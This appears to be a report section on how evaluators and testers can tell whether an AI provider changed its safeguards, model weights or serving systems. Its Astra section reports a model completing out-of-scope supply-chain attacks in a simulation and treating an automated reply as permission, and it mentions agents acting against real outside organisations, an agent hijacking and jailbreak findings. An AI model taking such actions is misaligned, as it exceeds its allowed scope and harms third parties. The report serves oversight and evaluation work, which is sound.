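Internal records can show what the company changed and when. For example, a deployment log might record that a new classifier went live on July 1 while the model file behind it stayed the same. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has used internal evidence to review Anthropic's risk reports. For its review of a pilot report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For its review of the February 2026 report, it used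 a version with five passages withheld from the public, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion that relies on nonpublic evidence, so readers can see which ones they have to take on trust.

An evaluator with access to the weights can compare two versions of a model number by number. This detects even slight adapter training that tests of the model's answers can miss. The comparison does not show what the change does, and it is useful only if the developer serves customers with those same weights.

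### The UK tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, and published the results on September 28, 2026. AISI wanted to know whether the model would attack software outside the scope of its task. The tests ran in a simulation and touched no live systems.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never carried out a supply-chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Such attacks reach their targets through software the targets rely on. Astra still occasionally completed them after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply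 as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

This is mainly evidence about the model's disposition. A test of the public product could easily have missed it, because OpenAI built its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, and Astra might have looked no worse than its predecessors with the classifiers on. But the percentages count completed attacks, so some of the increase could come from greater skill rather than greater willingness. AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour in response.

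The results also don't show how many of these attacks OpenAI's classifiers would have stopped, because Help Net Security gives no matching figure with the classifiers on. Ordinary customers can't repeat the test, since they can't turn the classifiers off.

In December AISI reported a second test, this time of capability. It used a range (a simulated network for practising attacks) called Zero Energy, which represented a company with hardened defences and no deliberately planted route in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of the capability but leave some doubt about its reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would also do this about one time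 in 20.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 and 15.4 hours per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that the task was easier than a real attack because the network had no human defenders and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. Still, AISI believes the models can probably do more than it measured, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI regards the results as a minimum.

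The press accounts say that the safeguards were off but don't specify whether the models kept their refusal training. If they did, it didn't stop them from finishing the test. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the released model has tighter safeguards and requires extra vetting for wider access. The two statements are compatible because OpenAI's reply concerns what the public can obtain, while AISI measured what the model can do. "Pre-release" also leaves open whether the released version has the same weights.

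Testing without classifiers carries risks. In an earlier exercise, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two ranges, with the classifiers off and the internet on to resemble the conditions of a capable human attacker. Some agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. OpenAI counts 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. OpenAI also confirms that AISI had disabled the classifiers to measure underlying capability. AISI kept the internet off for Zero Energy.

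### CAISI and the safeguards on Fable 5

Much less is public about the tests of Fable 5 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. When Anthropic announced the model's return, it wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the earlier and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong".

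That sentence omits the number of attempts, the length of testing and the success rate. It also leaves out whether the new safeguards did better than the old, and whether CAISI also had the model without them. It comes from the company whose product CAISI tested. An outsider can learn that a government body looked at two sets of safeguards, which fits Anthropic's account of a new classifier, but not whether the weights stayed the same.

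Other published tests of Fable's safeguards have more detail. SC Media reports a public bug bounty with about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that worked only on particular, simpler tasks. In one test of Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards attached, 10a Labs tried for 20 hours to create ransomware and failed. This design comes closer to testing the outer layer alone, but Opus also has refusal training. Running the same attempts on Opus without Fable's safeguards would show how much they added.

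CAISI's work with OpenAI shows that a published account can include useful findings. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, helped CAISI's team understand how the system's parts fit together. CAISI later found two new vulnerabilities in the released product and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, in an attack that worked about half the time. The weakness was in the whole system, so a test of the model alone would probably not have found it.

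Both institutes have had access to Anthropic's systems at various stages of development, as Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes. In June 2026 Anthropic promised the US government early access to its most capable models and the safeguards around them, so that officials could test both before release. It also promised to share new safeguards it builds in response to jailbreaks. These arrangements do not commit either side to publishing the results. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that an executive order that month asked companies to provide new models 30 days before general release, but divided the testing among several agencies instead of giving CAISI the central role.

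### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised the same that day. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and hopes to do this work itself, argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper points out that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, including whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. An evaluator who receives only the finished model before its release can't check the coverage of product-layer safeguards like these monitors.

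Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. On October 15 the company announced, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

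| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | With Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may object to a redaction in public without revealing what it covers.

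Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits to evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries architectural details could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. This restriction should not prevent METR from checking whether a particular safety update changed the weights, because deployment records or a comparison of two model files could show this without revealing how the network works.

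OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in late September.

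Critics doubt how independent these evaluators can be. The companies choose them, and CNA reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic later became more flexible. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its evaluations and already runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators opposed such commercial ties.

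Interviews are only useful if employees feel free to speak. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, such a dispute may make other staff more cautious.

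Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Apollo is concerned with the risk that a model secretly works against its developer, but the format would also suit claims about safeguards. For example, a developer could state, "We replaced the cyber classifier on July 1 and did not change the model's weights," and someone with access to the records could confirm this in a sentence.

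### Proving which model produced an answer

Cryptography could reduce the need to trust either the developer or the evaluator. The cheapest method is for the developer to publish a hash of the weights, a short code calculated from the whole file:

C = H(w)

Here w is the weights, H is a public hash function and C is the resulting code. The common SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit code. Changing one bit of the weights produces an entirely different C, and nobody can work out the weights from C. If Anthropic had published a hash of Fable's stored weights in June 2026 and an evaluator had found the same hash in July, the stored weights would have been the same in both months.

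Calculating a hash takes very little computation. But without an independent check, a published hash is only another statement by the company, because customers can't see which file runs on its servers. A changed hash also doesn't show how much the model changed, since completely retraining the model and rounding the same weights to save memory would both produce a new hash.

Trusted hardware can connect the hash to the model in use. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The check works roughly as follows:

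1. The processor calculates hashes of the weights and software that it loads into the protected area.
2. The user sends a new random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old reply.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the random number with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones.

The software can then sign each answer together with the exact input it received. The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer, but the method is fast. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language model requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues consider trusted hardware promising for detecting substituted models, but stress that it works only if providers adopt it.

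The third method, verifiable inference, replaces trust in the chip with a mathematical proof. In a zero-knowledge proof, the provider shows that it knows weights w for which

H(w) = C and M(w, x, s) = y

where x is the input, s is the random seed and y is the answer, without revealing w. Cai and colleagues describe the extra computation as substantial for large models. *zkLLM* (2024), one of the systems they cite, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. That might be acceptable for an occasional audit but not for every message in a chat app.

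All three methods cover only what is inside the proof. A classifier in front of the protected area can stop a request before the model receives it, leaving no answer to sign. The developer can make that classifier stricter without changing the hash. If a router sends the request to another model, the user can see that the answer lacks a valid signature, but not why the router intervened. The user could detect a hidden sentence in the system prompt only if the proof reveals the full input or lets the user check it.

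Interventions inside the running model are harder to classify. If Fable's June safeguard used a steering vector, a hash of the weights would not have revealed it. A hash that also covered the software would change when the developer added the steering code, but not necessarily when it switched on existing code. To prove that a safeguard has not changed, the developer would also have to include the classifier, its threshold and the routing rules in the proof. Attackers could use some of that information, so developers have a reason to publish only the hashes and let an evaluator inspect the contents.

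### What the law requires when one layer changes

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

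A new classifier in front of an unchanged model does not clearly trigger a transparency report. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 post about Fable's biology safeguards described a retrained classifier and announced no new model, so it probably disclosed more than this rule required. A large developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, but adjusting a threshold within the existing framework would not normally count as a material change. The framework covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it would not cover ChatGPT's routing of emotional conversations.

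When the weights change but the safeguards around them do not, whether a report is required depends on the size of the change. A successor such as Fable 5.1 clearly requires one, while a short round of refusal training may not. The report must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but it need not separate the effects of training from those of classifiers. However, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so what a developer chooses to say has some legal weight.

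New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, so the same uncertainty about small changes is likely to remain. However, developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. An incident report might reveal that a filter had failed, but a routine update to the filter would not lead to one.

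The European Union's rules come closer to covering both layers, though mostly in documents the public doesn't see. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. They must update the report when they have reason to believe their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include further training and material changes in how the model is used or built into other systems. Removing a classifier from an unchanged model could therefore require an update if the safety case relied on that classifier.

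Under the code, the public gets at most a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. But signatories commit to giving independent evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only version if one exists.

Under the Commission's guidelines on modified models, a company that alters someone else's model usually becomes legally responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Refusal training and fine-tuning that removes refusals both use far less. When the original developer retrains its model, the guidelines treat the result as a later stage of the same model. The developer must keep its technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request, but does not have to publish it.

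## Ruling out other causes and weighing the evidence

Most outsiders can't see a developer's deployment records, so they have to infer why answers got worse after a safety announcement. The announcement can mislead them, because developers constantly change their products for reasons unrelated to safety, and some of these changes look very much like a new safeguard.

### Ordinary changes that resemble safeguards

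Shorter reasoning, like safe-completion training, can make the answer to a hard chemistry question shallower. OpenAI made "Standard" the default setting for GPT-5's reasoning mode, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a new ‘thinking’ control*. For Plus subscribers, it replaced a longer setting called "Extended". In June 2026 OpenAI renamed the two settings "Medium" and "High" (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026), so anyone comparing answers from before and after the renaming has to match the settings first.

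A developer may also change the served model to make a product faster. The Decoder reports that OpenAI removed the router for users on its free and $5 plans, who then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, by default. Some of them probably noticed weaker answers to hard questions of every kind, not only sensitive ones.

One name can cover several versions of a model. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, 2026, and again on June 24. The May update changed the model's style and removed canvas, a tool for writing and coding. A week after the May update, OpenAI began upgrading ChatGPT's memory, which carries details from past chats into new ones. Paying users in the US got the upgrade first. Two people could therefore get different answers to the same question because of their plan, country or chat history.

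Default settings can cause similar confusion. *API-TAIL* found that the developer of a model it audited ran the model with a presence penalty of about 1.5, which makes a model less likely to reuse words. The developer's own service passed the paper's test only because the test allowed for such penalties. Quantization, which compresses the weights, also tends to affect answers on every subject, so it is a poor explanation for a change confined to chemistry.

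### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had worsened, and some accused Anthropic of lowering quality to save money. Willison (2025) quotes the company's reply that it never intentionally lowers quality "as a result of demand or other factors". Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models.

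| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Models affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | August 5 | Some requests went to servers configured for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | September 4 to 18 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | A wrong setting made some very unlikely tokens probable | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | By September 2 |
| Token selection | Late August | Software sometimes dropped the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 to 12 |

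The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. A tester who sent 15 separate requests would have had about an 11% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once at the lower rate and a 93% chance at the higher one. After a wrong server answered, later messages in the same conversation tended to go to it too, so some users got many bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

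Corrupted output was fairly easy to recognise as a fault because Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious errors appeared in code. A dropped token is harder to recognise. If the software drops a token that would have started a helpful answer, the model may refuse instead. The postmortem mentions no refusals of this kind, but a user who received one could easily have blamed new safety training.

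The token selection fault was also intermittent. Some steps in the calculation used more precise numbers than others, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025, when it corrected this mismatch. The workaround had been hiding a separate bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. That method could return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

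Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company at first acknowledged only that Opus 4.1 had been worse for 56.5 hours, as Willison reported, and added other models later.

The faults also varied by platform. Corrupted output did not affect Amazon's or Google's cloud services, and misrouting on Amazon's service peaked at only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Someone comparing Amazon's service with Anthropic's API might have suspected a safeguard that existed only on the API. The best evidence against a safeguard was that the faults were unrelated to topic.

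### Claude Code and Codex

Users of Claude Code complained again in spring 2026, and this time the causes lay in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, describes three changes:

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
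- On March 26 it introduced a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it on every later turn as well, so Claude forgot why it had made earlier decisions. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a system prompt instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It removed the instruction on April 20, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

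Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had a real basis but that the models were not to blame.

The new instruction took effect on the day Opus 4.7 launched. Anthropic had tried to reduce that model's cyber capabilities in training, and the launch also brought new blocks. A programmer disappointed by Opus 4.7 that week could have blamed the training, the blocks or the prompt. Testing Opus 4.6 in Claude Code before and after the change would have helped, because it received the same instruction and any drop in its scores could not have come from the new weights. Comparing Opus 4.7 in Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on the API would also have helped, because the instruction did not apply to the API.

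Trials of unrelated features made the deletion bug harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and another, which changed how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic's engineers could therefore test the product without seeing the bug.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the tool became less accurate when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation. Users were also connecting more outside tools, although OpenAI's tests favoured simple setups. To narrow the search, the team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a change on or off, often for only some users. It also tested two months of prompt changes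 and ruled them out.

The team also found a bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may choose. The bug could make the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The foreign characters that appeared in Claude's answers two months earlier had a different cause, so even a distinctive symptom may not identify the fault.

People can also mistake a safeguard for an ordinary fault. When Codex users complained about reaching their usage limits too quickly, OpenAI traced some of the reports to its abuse-prevention systems, which had wrongly restricted some accounts. Claude Code users made the same complaint in 2026, and Anthropic believes the deletion bug was responsible.

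### What each explanation predicts

The table compares four explanations for a change in a system's answers. "Unrelated serving change" includes faults, compressed weights, shorter reasoning and new default prompts. Neutral prompts are unrelated to the restricted topic.

| Observation | Outer classifier or router | Retrained model | Hidden conditional intervention | Unrelated serving change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
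| Marked blocks | More, if the provider reports them | No change | No change | No change, but perhaps more errors |
| Answers to neutral prompts | Same | Usually different | Same | Often different, sometimes only on some requests |
| Answers on the restricted topic | Blocked, or written by another model | More refusals or different content | Weaker, under the same model name | Affected about as much as other subjects |
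| Harmless related tasks | Some blocks, same scores on the rest | Same scores after refusal training, usually lower if the skill is gone | Lower scores where the detector fires | Lower scores on unrelated tasks too |
| Other surfaces | May differ | Same wherever the new version runs | May differ | Often differ by hardware or product |
| Speed of reversal | Fast | Fast if the developer restores old weights, slow if it trains again | Fast | Fast once the developer finds the cause |

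No row separates all four explanations. For example, neutral prompts can't distinguish retraining from a serving change, and Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their log probability test. The details of a change can still provide clues. On one service, the reported tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. The team attributes this to a superficial change in the tokenizer.

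A new system prompt is especially easy to confuse with retraining. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes software that identified the underlying model with 98% accuracy from a few turns of ordinary conversation. It was much less reliable at recognising system prompts it had not seen before, scoring 0.768 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The speed of a reversal is weak evidence of whether the model itself changed. On November 27, 2026, Anthropic deployed a fix for errors in Claude Fable 5.2 six minutes after its first public notice, according to Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). The routing fault of 2025 was also a serving problem, but it lasted a month. A developer can also undo retraining quickly if it has kept the old weights.

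### A worked example with chemistry questions

Suppose a developer announces only "new protections for chemistry questions". A tester has 40 harmless chemistry questions and saved answers from the developer's chat app. The app used to give useful answers to 38 of them and now does so for 22.

The tester first sets *prior odds*, which express how likely each explanation seems before any further evidence. They are 12 for a classifier or router, 5 for retraining, 1 for a hidden intervention and 2 for an unrelated serving change, or 60%, 25%, 5% and 10%. The classifier comes first because developers can add one quickly. The tester then makes three observations:

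1. The data behind the app's replies contains no block marker and no change of model name.
2. The API's answers to neutral prompts match those saved before the announcement.
3. The API still gives useful answers to 37 of the 40 chemistry questions.

For each explanation, the tester estimates the probability of each observation if that explanation were true. All the numbers here are invented.

| Explanation | Prior odds | No marker in app | Neutral API answers match | API answers chemistry | Product | Result |
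|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier or router | 12 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 2.05 | 67% |
| Retrained model | 5 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3% |
| Hidden intervention | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 15% |
| Serving change | 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 15% |

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation is its product divided by the sum of all four products. For the classifier, the product is 12 × 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 2.05 and the sum is 3.05, so its probability is 67%. The evidence almost eliminates retraining, because a retrained model should behave differently on the API too. The classifier's probability rises by only seven percentage points because the missing marker counts against it, while a hidden intervention becomes three times as likely as before.

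This calculation assumes that the observations are independent under each explanation, which is doubtful because two of them come from the API. If the developer had so far released the retrained model only in the app, the API would still be running the old version, which would explain both observations. The tester gave this possibility a 10% chance when estimating the third observation. In that case the neutral answers would match 95% of the time, so the probability of both API observations under retraining is 0.10 × 0.95, or 0.095. Multiplying the two figures in the table gives only 0.02.

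The same correction applies to a serving change confined to the app, like those in Claude Code, and raises its figure from 0.25 to 0.475. The classifier's probability then falls to 54%, below its prior, and the serving change's rises to 22%. Retraining and the hidden intervention get 12% each. The tester could reduce this problem by also sending neutral prompts through the app.

The result also depends heavily on the 0.30 probability of a missing marker. If the developer documents that the app marks every block, the tester might lower that figure to 0.02. With the corrected API figures, the classifier's probability would then drop from 54% to 7%. Reading the documentation could therefore matter more than sending another hundred neutral prompts.

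So far the tester has assumed that the developer changed only one thing. That may be wrong, since OpenAI's October 2025 work on sensitive conversations combined retraining with routing. The tester could move 2 of the classifier's 12 parts to a fifth explanation, a classifier combined with retraining. Given the original observations, this combination has a probability of only about 1%.

It matters much more if the observations conflict. Suppose the app's data did contain block markers and the API's neutral answers had changed. Using only these two observations, the tester would get the following:

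| Explanation | Markers in app | Neutral API answers changed | Result with four explanations | Result with five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier or router | 0.70 | 0.05 | 58% | 20% |
| Retrained model | 0.05 | 0.80 | 28% | 11% |
| Hidden intervention | 0.05 | 0.05 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Serving change | 0.10 | 0.50 | 14% | 6% |
| Classifier and retraining | 0.70 | 0.80 | Not considered | 63% |

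With four explanations, the tester would put the chance of retraining at 28%. Adding the combination as a fifth raises it to about 74%, because the combination predicts both observations and no single change does. The tester would still not know how much each change contributed to the 16 lost answers, but could start by counting the block markers among them.

### What to record before a change

These comparisons require answers from before the announcement, and it may be too late to collect them afterwards. For example, when OpenAI removed GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT on June 12, 2026, existing conversations continued on GPT-5.5.

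The tester needs a fixed set of prompts that includes neutral questions, questions on topics a developer might restrict, and harmless tasks that need the same skills. Each answer needs a date and time. Collecting several answers to each prompt on at least two days helps show how much the answers vary from day to day when no change has been announced.

Saving the full response is much better than saving only a score. Each record should include the complete text, stop code, policy category, name of the answering model, token counts, delay and any error message. Short tests are cheaper, but Chauvin and colleagues note that testing only the first token could miss a setting that makes answers end sooner. Complete logs can also help answer questions that nobody had thought of when the logs were collected. During the 2026 complaints, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, audited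 6,852 Claude Code session files containing more than 234,000 tool calls, according to *Mystery solved* (2026), a reposted press report.

The record should also include the temperature, reasoning effort, system prompt if known, software version, account, plan and country. Version 2.1.101 of Claude Code fixed its deletion bug, for example, so a tester who had noted the version could have separated sessions from before and after the fix. Each test should start in a new conversation with memory off. In ChatGPT, a Temporary Chat does not use existing memories.

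Testers should send the same prompts on the same day through the app, the API and, if possible, a cloud reseller, because updates may reach these surfaces at different times. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status page for the 2025 faults, marks them as resolved on September 17, while according to the postmortem, the routing fix had reached Amazon's service by September 18.

A control model helps catch faults in the test itself. The best control is an open model that the tester runs locally, with the same weights and software each time. If its scores change, the problem is probably in the prompts or the scoring. A second commercial model in the same product is also useful. If both models get worse on the same day, as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did with the new prompt in Claude Code, a change in the product is more likely than simultaneous retraining.

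Copies of release notes, documentation and status pages help date other changes. In September 2026, Sonnet 5.5 became the default Sonnet model on Anthropic's API. An outage followed the next day, and the company had not disclosed its cause when NDTV Profit's *Claude Outage* appeared. A tester who compared results from before and after those two days without knowing these dates could have confused the new model with a fault. Requests that fail during an outage should count as errors rather than refusals.

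Cost limits how long testers can keep this up. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. They suggest using cheap, frequent tests to decide when a more thorough investigation is worthwhile. For example, a tester could send a few short prompts every hour and run the full set once a month, as well as whenever responses to the short prompts suggest a change. The tester should also run the full set after every safety announcement, because the short prompts are neutral and may miss changes in how the system handles sensitive requests.
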